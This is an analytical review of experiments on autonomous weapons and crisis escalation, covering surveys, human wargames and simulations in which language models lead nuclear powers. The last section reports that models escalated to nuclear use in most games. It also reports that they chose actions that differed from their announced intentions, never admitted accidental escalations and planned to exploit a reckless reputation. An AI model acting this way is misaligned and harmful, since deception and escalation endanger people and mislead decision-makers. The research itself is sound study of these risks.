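Among the public in 2023, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when a computer controlled the launch, compared with 10.9% when Putin controlled it. Still, between 42% and 47% supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's commitment to NATO and to some respondents' suspicion that Russia was bluffing. They found no consistent sign that the effect of automation depended on how hawkish people were or how much they thought they knew about AI.

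Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening, and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. None of these changed significantly. One likely reason is that any nuclear threat alarmed most respondents, so automation could add little. An automated threat might therefore provoke little more rearmament than the same threat with a person in charge. A state would still face a backlash for making either threat. In the earlier version, explicit nuclear threats of both kinds raised support for much higher defence spending compared with a vague warning.

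Each MP had first read a vague warning, in which Putin told NATO to keep its missiles and aircraft away but did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control moved the MPs by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing his line. Automating the threat moved them by a further 0.18 points, about half as much.

The nine-point shift among MPs amounts to ten or eleven people. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. Researchers usually accept anything below 5%, but the MPs answered questions on three outcomes, and a strict correction for this would lower the limit to about 1.7%, which the result narrowly misses. The MPs could also see exactly what had changed between the two threats, which may have led some to treat the change as important.

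Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for the website War on the Rocks. They note that many respondents did not change their views.

### Why automation made people readier to back down

The MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat, even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for this threat, because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer. An MP who puts the chance of nuclear use at 39% but thinks it could be far higher may prefer to back down rather than take the risk. The MPs may also have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down if they could point to something as unprecedented as a computer with nuclear weapons.

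The public's answers are puzzling too. In the inequality from deterrence theory, B's decision depends on p − q, where p is the chance of a strike if B resists and q is the chance of a strike even if it yields. In 2023, automation raised the public's estimate of p by 12.3 points and its estimate of q by slightly more than 13. Since p − q did not grow, the inequality implies that automation should not have made people readier to yield. Among the MPs, p − q fell from 12.2 points to 10.9, though a change that small may be due to chance.

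Perhaps respondents reacted to the total danger without considering how much of it yielding would remove. Threats from an error-prone machine could then coerce people more effectively than the theory predicts, since its errors would add to their fear. Or respondents may have expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave way. The risk of a mistaken launch would then last only as long as the crisis, which would be a good reason to end it quickly. The explanation about voters would also fit the inequality, because an easier excuse makes yielding less damaging and so lowers c. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

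These results depend on respondents accepting that the system existed and was turned on. A real government would have to judge that, knowing that its rival might be bluffing. If respondents had thought Putin's claim only 50% likely to be true and adjusted their answers in proportion, the 12.3-point increase would have been about six points. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test this by varying how certain the claim was.

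The experiment's questions also covered only some of the ways Britain could respond: conventional strikes on Russian forces, other military help for Estonia, military spending and nuclear disarmament. No reported question covered whether NATO should put its own nuclear forces on alert or try to destroy the launch system before it could fire. Someone who opposed bombing Russian troops in Estonia might still have supported either step.

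The evidence suggests that automating nuclear launch makes an opponent somewhat more cautious about using conventional force. It is weak evidence about autonomous conventional weapons, because respondents were weighing a possible nuclear strike on their own country, a far greater loss than a patrol of armed drones could cause. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the effect might extend to conventional threats but leave the question to later research.

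### What people think of their own side's autonomous weapons

A government that expects its voters to object to autonomous weapons may hesitate to acquire them, even if a rival has them. In early polls, most people did object. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. Opinion varied widely between countries. In Britain 54% were opposed and 21% in favour, while in India half were in favour.

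These polls asked about the weapons without giving a reason to use them. Horowitz had already given Americans such reasons in an experiment described in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Support rose when he told them that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops. *Adopting AI* (2023), based on American surveys from 2018 and 2020, found a similar pattern. The average support score for autonomous weapons was 2.03, but it rose to 2.31 when the situation was highly important to national security.

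*Algorithmic Aversion?* examined people's reasons more closely in an experiment where 999 Americans read about a United Nations-backed operation against insurgents and chose between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one. Respondents were reluctant to choose the autonomous drone at first, but their preferences shifted quickly towards it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that military leaders would take responsibility for civilian deaths made no clear difference.

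These experiments surveyed only Americans, and many used terrorists or insurgents as the enemy, which might have inflated support for autonomous weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal*. Peace Research Center Prague summarises the results in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

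The experiment suggests that much of the opposition to autonomous weapons depends on how they perform, so it may fade if armies can show that their machines make fewer mistakes. It also suggests that people would not object more to using these weapons against another state than against terrorists. This second finding is relevant to a confrontation between two governments, though the aggressive state in the experiment may not have been able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

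*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a larger survey covering a wider range of military AI. In January 2026, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI on a scale of 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to finding and destroying enemy units "without human intervention". This last use was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89.

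That system may have been rated more favourably because it was described as a defence system. Jungherr and colleagues think that an offensive weapon would probably have provoked more principled opposition. People who believed more strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the fully autonomous system, but this belief had almost no relation to average support across all six uses. People who expected AI to benefit society were much more supportive of military AI, and hawkish people were somewhat more supportive.

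Unexpectedly, people who thought AI more dangerous were slightly more in favour of military AI, including the fully autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may have assumed other states were already building such systems and did not want their own to fall behind. If so, fear of a rival's weapons could encourage a public to accept delegation by its own military. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were also more supportive of military AI, which fits that explanation.

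These correlations are weaker evidence than an experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign respondents' fears. People who rate AI as highly dangerous may do so because they think it is powerful, and therefore useful to an army. To test whether one side's delegation encourages the other to delegate, a researcher would have to tell some respondents that a rival lets its weapons choose their own targets, tell others that it does not, and ask both groups what their own army should do.

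### Who gets the blame for a mistake

Delegation could also change whom people blame when a weapon hits the wrong target. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. They also placed less interpersonal trust (the kind one has in another person) in the more autonomous systems, but thought them about as reliable.

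If the public blames operators less, armed forces may face less pressure at home after a mistake. But people may blame commanders, manufacturers or the government instead, so less blame for the operator does not mean that nobody would be held responsible. The injured country may not care much about the operator, since its government has to decide whether to blame another government.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, came closer to that decision by asking American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon kills American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more deserved if the weapon used AI than if only people had been involved. This is evidence against the hope, raised by Leys's scenario of the Russian air-defence battery, that governments could avoid a fight by blaming a machine.

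Perhaps they thought the rival was reckless to use a machine that could make such a mistake, or feared that the mistake would happen again. Every copy of a faulty program has the same fault, whereas a person who misreads a radar screen may be the only one on duty who would have done so. Someone who believed the rival's explanation could therefore have a reason to attack its other machines before they fired too.

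Together, the two studies suggest that both sides could misjudge an accident. The public in the country that owns the machine may see a technical failure for which no soldier deserves much blame, while officials on the other side want retaliation. If the owner does little more than apologize, the other government may take this as indifference, and the mistake could lead to escalation that neither government wanted. The evidence is indirect, though, because Zwald and colleagues asked the public about dead civilians and Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg asked experts about dead American troops.

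It is also unclear whether the experts' view extends to larger retaliation. They might have thought an attack on the weapon that fired was more justified without supporting an attack on the base it came from. AI can be used without making a weapon autonomous, for example to analyse intelligence. In the same research, AI made experts more willing to punish a rival for a mistake, but they were less likely to take military action when AI rather than people had analysed their own side's intelligence.

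### The missing experiment on retaliation

No published experiment appears to vary whether an attack was autonomous and then measure support for larger conventional or nuclear retaliation. *Too Brutal for War* reports an experiment on how Americans judge military strikes with conventional, nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster and cyber weapons, which varied the weapon separately from the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Respondents had a clear ranking of the types of weapon, which suggests that they cared about the means of attack as well as its results. If people think of autonomous weapons as a separate class, they might want to punish an attack with one more severely, as Kallenborn's argument about swarms would imply. But the experiment did not include autonomous weapons, and it was about carrying out strikes, not responding to them.

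The missing experiment could use an incident like the patrol described at the start. A nuclear-armed rival's uncrewed jet shoots down a fighter over a disputed sea and kills its two crew members. One group of respondents would read that an officer on the ground fired the missile. A second would read that software chose the fighter as a target and an officer approved the shot. A third would read that the jet chose the target and fired by itself. The number of deaths, the place and the rival's earlier behaviour would be the same for all three groups.

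Without further detail, many people would assume that the autonomous jet had made a mistake and that the officer had fired on purpose, so any difference in their answers could come from beliefs about intent rather than autonomy. The researchers would therefore have to vary separately whether investigators concluded that the rival's government had wanted the shot, concluded that it was an error, or could not tell. In some versions, they could also replace the fighter with a radar that warns of nuclear attack, to test whether autonomy matters more when a nuclear force is involved.

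The answer options matter as much as the story. If a survey asks only whether to retaliate, researchers can't distinguish support for shooting down a drone from support for bombing a capital. Respondents should say whether they would support each of several steps, such as shooting down the rival's other drones, bombing the airfield they came from, starting a wider conventional campaign, or using a nuclear weapon. A separate question could ask whether their own country's air defences should now fire without waiting for approval.

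Nuclear retaliation would be the hardest response to study, because few people are likely to support it after a small incident. If 10% supported it when an officer fired and 13% when the jet fired by itself, researchers would need about 1,770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. They would need about 270 in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 52% in support for bombing an airfield. A sample of 117 MPs would be too small to detect the nuclear effect reliably. Researchers could interview officials about the conventional steps and use large public samples to study nuclear retaliation.

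The experiment should also run in several nuclear-armed countries. Indians and Pakistanis, who live next to a nuclear-armed rival and could have only minutes to respond to an attack, may answer differently from Americans and Britons. Respondents in every country should estimate how likely the rival is to attack again if their government retaliates and if it does not. These estimates would supply p and q and show whether people compare the two risks or react to the overall danger, which the Estonia results do not establish.

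If autonomy made no difference once respondents knew the rival's intent, the main danger would be uncertainty about whether the rival meant to fire, which a quick, believable explanation could reduce. If respondents still wanted harsher retaliation for the autonomous jet even after investigators had ruled the shot an error, an explanation would help much less, and the rival might have to ground its other jets to calm the crisis.

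## Wargames with human players

In a wargame, several people play commanders or ministers in an invented crisis and have to agree on a plan, so researchers can record their arguments as well as their choice. Survey respondents, by contrast, decide alone, usually within minutes. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, distinguish games that explore a new problem from games designed for many groups to play. An exploratory game can reveal a danger that nobody had considered, but showing whether a particular detail matters requires repeated play with only that detail changed. Players in both kinds of game know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real officials.

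### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In autumn 2017, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran seven games at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard University with 28 people who had military experience. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) summarises the games, and *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes them in full. Each team acted as an American planning cell at an air operations centre and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

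In the scenario, an American ally called Dakastan is in a border dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a remotely piloted MQ-1 Predator. The other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

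All three MC-12 teams recommended striking Katunia, and none of the Predator teams did. If aircraft type had made no difference, the three teams that chose to strike would all have been MC-12 teams only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg doesn't claim statistical proof from so few games and relies more on what the players said.

The Predator teams often joked about their loss. One player suggested sending Katunia a bill. An army officer on the same team asked where to bury the survivors, and summed up the team's view by saying, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But the teams did not want to ignore the attack, because they thought Katunia might shoot at a crewed aircraft next. One team threatened sanctions and planned to send fighters with future drones. Another sent a diplomatic protest, raised the alert level of American forces and flew another reconnaissance mission to show resolve.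 A third flew a show of force near the disputed area, which its members liked because it showed, without an attack, that they could destroy the missile site.

The MC-12 teams discussed the dead crew but never the cost of the aircraft. An army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three teams sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, knowing this was risky and broke international law. The teams still tried to limit the fighting. On one team, an army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile sites and a cyber officer wanted to hold off, so they settled on hitting a single site from friendly airspace. Another team chose to bomb aircraft hangars because few people were likely to be inside.

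Lin-Greenberg then presented a similar incident to 158 American military officers in a survey experiment that also varied what happened to the pilot. The officers chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with cases where the pilot was rescued or captured, so deaths alone do not explain the difference. Because one airstrike was the strongest option, the survey could not measure whether officers would have wanted anything larger.

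Losing an autonomous aircraft would probably produce much the same restraint, because nobody would be aboard. A higher price might weaken that restraint. The players thought of the Predator as old and nearly disposable, and it cost about $4 million, compared with $17 million for the MC-12. The uncrewed jets the US Air Force ordered in 2026 cost about $30 million each. But price may not matter much to leaders. After Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard.

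The games provide much less evidence about responses to an attack by an autonomous weapon. They varied what the United States lost, but a Katunian missile battery always fired the missile. The closest comparison is with the MC-12 teams, which all wanted to strike back after Americans died. Whether they would have held back if software had fired the missile is unknown. The experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey thought retaliation was more deserved in such a case, which suggests that the teams might not have held back.

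Restraint after losing a drone can also encourage the other side to shoot at drones. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone than its crewed aircraft. The main games show that e, the chance that one incident escalates, falls when the aircraft has no crew, and the separate game suggests that N, the number of incidents, rises. The games don't provide figures that would show which effect is larger.

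Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), extends the argument to real American and Israeli drone operations, but it is still about aircraft that people control remotely.

### Machines on both sides of a crisis at sea

RAND's 2020 study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, included a wargame with autonomous forces on both sides of a crisis. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, has published a move-by-move account.

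The crisis began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders, but the carrier was old-fashioned enough to operate without it. China then only watched as American and Japanese warships exercised around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences set to fire without human approval.

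An AI system chose China's next move, a blockade of one Japanese port by a single destroyer. The American players did not understand its purpose, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine attacks on shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their autonomous aircraft. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the crisis. China answered with a large missile attack on their fleets, which caused damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory. If the game had continued, the American side would have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

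RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts more weight on two other causes. China's AI chose an action that the Americans could not interpret, and the Chinese side could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft without killing anyone, which made those attacks seem safer than they were. Both fit the definition of inadvertent escalation, since China acted deliberately but misjudged the response. Neither requires machines to act faster than people can, so a slow machine that gives strange advice, or a cheap drone that an opponent is more willing to shoot at, could have the same effect.

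RAND reports that the players also tried to signal resolve by changing how much their systems could do without approval, much as Schelling's driver might throw away the steering wheel. The exercise around the Senkakus shows how such a signal can fail. Handing the missile defences to software may have made the threat to shoot down Chinese missiles more credible, but China had no need to fire any at that point and could challenge Japan at a port instead. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

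The United States and Japan mostly let people make decisions and put machines at risk, while China relied more on machines to decide and put more of its people at risk. RAND considers the American and Japanese arrangement less likely to cause escalation, because people can stop to think and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. Under the Chinese arrangement, software may do something nobody expected, and the response may kill a crew.

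Under the safer arrangement, however, China chose when to escalate and its opponents mostly reacted. A government that concluded from this game that slow human decisions lose the initiative might delegate more to machines, even though machine decisions were associated with escalation in the same game.

RAND calls its study exploratory, and a single game cannot show that the arrangements caused any of this. The two sides also had different aims, with China beginning by trying to impose its will while the United States and Japan defended the existing order. A more cautious group of players might have stopped after the failed blockade, whatever their software advised. To separate these influences, researchers would have to replay the crisis many times and sometimes give the Chinese players the American arrangement.

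RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, as Sacks's tripwire example of the brigade in West Berlin would suggest. Leys feared that South Korea would see the replacement of crewed forces with machines as a weaker commitment to defend it, but RAND also found that allies may not see it that way. Both findings can be true if the presence of American weapons reassures allies while an enemy cares more about whether Americans would die.

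Another RAND game suggests why uncrewed forces might attract attacks. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), players commanded American and Russian ground units of about company size, some with remotely operated or autonomous combat vehicles. They used the robotic vehicles to scout and often as bait, which makes sense once a war has started because the enemy gives away its position by shooting. In a crisis, a commander who used drones the same way would invite the incident the government was trying to avoid. The players also found that opponents could easily exploit the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles relative to autonomous and crewed ones, which gives an army a reason to delegate regardless of what its rival has delegated.

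### Not knowing what a rival's AI can do

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used 29 players, each with more than ten years of experience in national security, to test whether uncertainty about a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. The game covered AI throughout a rival's armed forces, intelligence agencies and government, mostly as an aid to human decisions, and autonomous weapons were only a small part of it. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, argues that less visible changes of this kind, such as changes in how information reaches leaders and how much time they have, may matter more than fully autonomous weapons.

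The players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute at sea with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups. One group received intelligence on how much AI Purple had, including that it was roughly equal to Green's. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how much or for what. Purple's moves followed a script that grew more violent over three rounds, whatever the players did.

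In the first round, before any fighting, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The overall strength of the measures did not differ significantly between players who knew about Purple's AI and players who did not, but their styles seemed to differ. Those who knew chose the mildest level ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Those who did not know chose more mid-level measures (60% of their choices, compared with 36%), which CSIS interprets as probing Purple's capabilities. Both groups also wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors, although some players worried that Purple's software might misclassify this as preparation to attack.

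By the third round, Purple had attacked Green's airfields, ports, early-warning radars and intelligence satellites with conventional weapons and had threatened to use nuclear ones. Players who knew about Purple's AI responded with limited strikes and hoped to leave Purple a way out. Those who did not know chose significantly stronger conventional attacks, which they justified as escalating to end the crisis. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought their actions were to lead to nuclear escalation.

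The groups also gave different reasons for choosing targets, though their choices did not differ significantly. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred to attack the systems that helped its leaders decide, to slow the war and give people time to respond. Players who did not know preferred to destroy its weapons, since they could not tell what an attack on its software would do. Some of them worried that if they cut Purple's communications, its algorithms would work from old information and give worse advice. The same attack could therefore slow a crisis or make it more dangerous, depending on how Purple's software was built. CSIS warns that blinding a rival could set off its automated nuclear launch system, if it had one.

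CSIS takes the lack of difference between the groups in the first round as evidence against the view that AI makes escalation more likely. The design cannot support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. Testing it would require a third group whose rival had none, which CSIS suggests for future work. With about 15 players in each group, the game could also reliably detect only a very large difference. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a difference would have to be about as large as the standard deviation of answers within a group.

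The one significant result, on conventional attacks, also needs replication. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowing about Purple's AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one of six would appear significant at the usual 5% level. Players in the same group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have changed several answers. Lin-Greenberg avoided this problem by counting each team as one case, but this left only seven cases.

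The result is still plausible, because B's officers might hit the airfield harder to be safe if they did not know whether A's patrol aircraft would fire by themselves. The game supports that possibility for conventional force but gives no evidence of greater readiness to use nuclear weapons.

### A rival inside the nuclear command system

Many analysts expect a state to use nuclear weapons early if it fears that an attack will soon leave it unable to use them. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this with 580 players in 115 teams, far more than any of the other games had. The players included soldiers, officials, academics and people from industry, and 71% were American. They met at sites including the US Naval War College and Stanford University, and in countries including Norway, Thailand and Argentina.

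Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded, readied its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Schneider and colleagues randomly varied whether a team had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time, and whether the team learned that the neighbour had a similar cyberattack against it. People would decide whether to use the cyberattack, and the scenario included no autonomous weapons.

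| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack on the neighbour, and a secure system of its own | 41% | 21% |
| A cyberattack on the neighbour, and a vulnerable system of its own | 38% | 11% |
| Only a vulnerable system | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, about ten teams (9%) did, all of which had the cyberattack. If having it made no difference, the chance that all of them would come from the half of teams that had it would be well under 1%. The teams most willing to use nuclear weapons were thus the ones that could do the most damage to their neighbour's arsenal and had the least reason to fear for their own. Many teams in the second crisis also looked for ways to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces with air strikes or special forces.

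Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Those teams had been told in their instructions that the cyberattack would probably work, so their confidence was partly reasonable. But they had also been told that nobody knew how long the effect would last, and a disarming attack could be fatal if its effect ended an hour too soon. The closest parallel among autonomous weapons is a state that thinks its drones can find and destroy a rival's missile launchers. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggested that such a state might become bolder. The wargame result is the best experimental evidence for that concern, though it involves cyberattacks rather than autonomous weapons.

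The vulnerable teams behaved very differently from what the pre-emption model seems to predict. None of those that had no cyberattack of their own used nuclear weapons, and about 60% of their players in the first crisis said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Several explained that they doubted their weapons would launch.

That explanation limits how far the result applies to autonomous weapons. If a state's launch orders may already fail, its expected loss from striking first (F in the pre-emption model) rises, and it has more reason to wait. But if a swarm is approaching its launchers, they still work until the swarm arrives, so the state could lose a great deal by waiting without having any new doubt about its ability to fire now. The games therefore weaken the general claim that fear leads to early nuclear use, but they do not directly test the fear that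 armed drones would create.

Vulnerability also led many teams to plan either to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or to automate the launch, and this effect may be more dangerous in the long run. One team wrote that it would stress its "dead hand orders" and tell the neighbour that it would also die if it struck first. Another planned to protect its command system by cutting it off and letting it run autonomously. A third gave lower-ranking commanders part of its nuclear force, to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. It planned to tell the neighbour about this arrangement.

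These plans are the clearest sign in any of the games that a threat to a state's forces can lead it to delegate in turn. They concern nuclear launch, where delegation is most dangerous, but only some of them involve machines. An officer given advance authority to launch can still refuse. The third team's plan is still alarming because it treats an attack on command systems as a reason for nuclear retaliation. If the neighbour's drones destroyed a radar that served both nuclear and conventional forces, an officer might reasonably think that such an attack had taken place.

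A three-hour game makes automation look easier than it is. The teams could order an automated launch system by writing a sentence, but a real government would need one that engineers had already built and tested. A government can give commanders advance authority with just an order, so that is the more likely response in a sudden crisis. The game also had no opposing team. It cannot show whether the neighbour would have believed the threat, or whether any of these arrangements would have led to a launch by mistake.

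### Why the games disagree

Lin-Greenberg's players treated the loss of a drone as minor, while in RAND's game attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. The results probably differ because Lin-Greenberg's teams responded once to a single loss, whereas RAND's players lost several machines during a blockade that was itself a serious threat, and their opponents kept testing them. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken as losses mount, particularly for a state with few drones, and RAND's game gives one example of what might follow.

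The games also differed in whose decisions they observed. All of Lin-Greenberg's main teams were responding to a shoot-down, with no opponent who might take their restraint as a reason to attack again. In RAND's game, the players deciding whether to shoot at machines could watch how their opponents reacted. A one-sided game can isolate a victim's response to a shoot-down, but testing whether that response leads to more shoot-downs requires an opponent.

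The disagreement about uncertainty is easier to explain. In the CSIS game, players who knew less about their rival's AI used more conventional force. In the games by Schneider and colleagues, players who were unsure of their own nuclear systems held back. A government that is unsure of its own weapons has reason not to use them, while one that is unsure of its enemy's weapons may want to destroy as many as it can. Autonomous weapons could cause both kinds of doubt. B might not know what A's drones will do, and might also worry that A has found a way to fool B's drones.

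In all the games, most players tried to avoid the most extreme options. About nine in ten teams in the second nuclear crisis did not use nuclear weapons, even after an invasion. CSIS's more aggressive group kept to conventional strikes, and Lin-Greenberg's angriest teams picked targets that would limit deaths. This restraint is reassuring, but the players were mostly American, and none of them faced losing a real war. They may also have been reluctant to start a nuclear war in front of their colleagues.

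Some of these results deserve more weight than others. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* criticizes wargames for normally having few runs and uncontrolled variables, and argues that most games presented as scientific tests lack adequate controls. The games by Schneider and colleagues come closest to avoiding these problems. Lin-Greenberg's games are far smaller, but the contrast between teams was complete and the survey of officers supports it. The CSIS result on conventional force is suggestive, and RAND's game is most useful as a source of hypotheses.

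None of the games varied whether a person or a machine fired a fatal shot. They also never tested the players' two most dangerous plans against each other, because the teams played separate games with no live opponent. Some of the teams that had a cyberattack used it on their neighbour's nuclear command system. Among those whose own systems were secure, 45% did so even in the first crisis. One team with a vulnerable system had ordered its commanders to retaliate against that kind of attack with nuclear weapons.

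## Simulated crises in which language models decide

In the patrol example, A delegates at most the decision to fire. People still decide what follows, such as whether to bomb an airfield or threaten nuclear war. Since 2024, researchers have also simulated crises in which language models (programs that learn to write text from huge collections of it) play the national leaders. These studies suggest what might happen if leaders also delegated the decision to escalate, or followed a machine's advice under pressure.

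### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the simulation that drew the most attention. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, simulated crises between two invented nuclear powers, each led by one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

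On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from an escalation ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a value but showed the models only its description. Complete surrender had a value of −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a single tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike 450, and a strategic nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population 1,000.

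The scoring favoured escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game immediately. The rules treated a game as mutual destruction only if both sides chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn, so a model could win by launching alone. In the pre-emption model's terms, a side lost much less by striking first than by being struck. Threats to destroy cities also gained less territory until either side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one.

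No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Tactical nuclear actions rarely made the opponent step back. The paper gives two different figures for how often they did, 14% and 18%.

### What the 95% figure counts

Newspapers reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, but accounts differ on what the figure means. Payne uses it for two separate results. In 95% of games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. At least one side reached tactical nuclear use, defined as any action valued at 450 or more, also in 95% of games.

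Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of 21 games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%, which is close to the average of the three models' individual rates (86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2) but is not the share of games. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne confirms that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in almost all games.

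However, two of the options above 450 are threats. One is to target the enemy's cities and demand surrender, and the other is to prepare a strategic strike as a last warning. A model that jumped straight to either would count as having used tactical nuclear weapons without firing one, so the share of games in which a weapon exploded may be somewhat lower than 95%.

### Chosen and accidental escalation

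Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action up to three steps higher on the ladder. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

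They caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen the last warning, one step below strategic war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, three steps below strategic war. Gemini started the third war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent enemy attack.

The blog post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents in Payne's simulation could only make an action more violent. Real accidents can also weaken an attack, for example when a missile fails to launch. The post criticises Payne for counting accidental actions in each model's totals and for describing GPT-5.2 as willing to start a strategic war that it never chose. According to the post, even the most aggressive model took actions at or above the tactical level on at most 11% of its moves.

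The objection is strong against Payne's comparison of the models. Claude never reached strategic war, but it reached the threat to destroy cities, two steps below, ten times. Suppose Claude chose that step all ten times, each choice carried a 10% chance of accidental escalation, and escalations of one, two and three steps were equally likely. Claude would then have had about a 50% chance of starting at least one strategic war by accident. It may have avoided strategic war partly by luck, though neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 ever chose to start one.

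Accidents may also have inflated the 95% figure, since a model that only threatened a nuclear strike was one step from carrying it out. Jacobs's press article, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly described unintended escalation as models choosing actions beyond what their own reasoning supported, but the game had imposed those actions on them.

The models' behaviour after an accident is more relevant to autonomous weapons. Payne prompted them to consider telling the opponent that the escalation had been unintended, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and some models planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness they had gained from an accident. Unlike Moscow in Leys's air-defence scenario, Payne's models never blamed a malfunction to avoid a fight, perhaps because the scoring rewarded the side that looked more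 dangerous and gave it no way to prove that an accident was genuine.

### How much the instructions matter

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical level 17% of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another.

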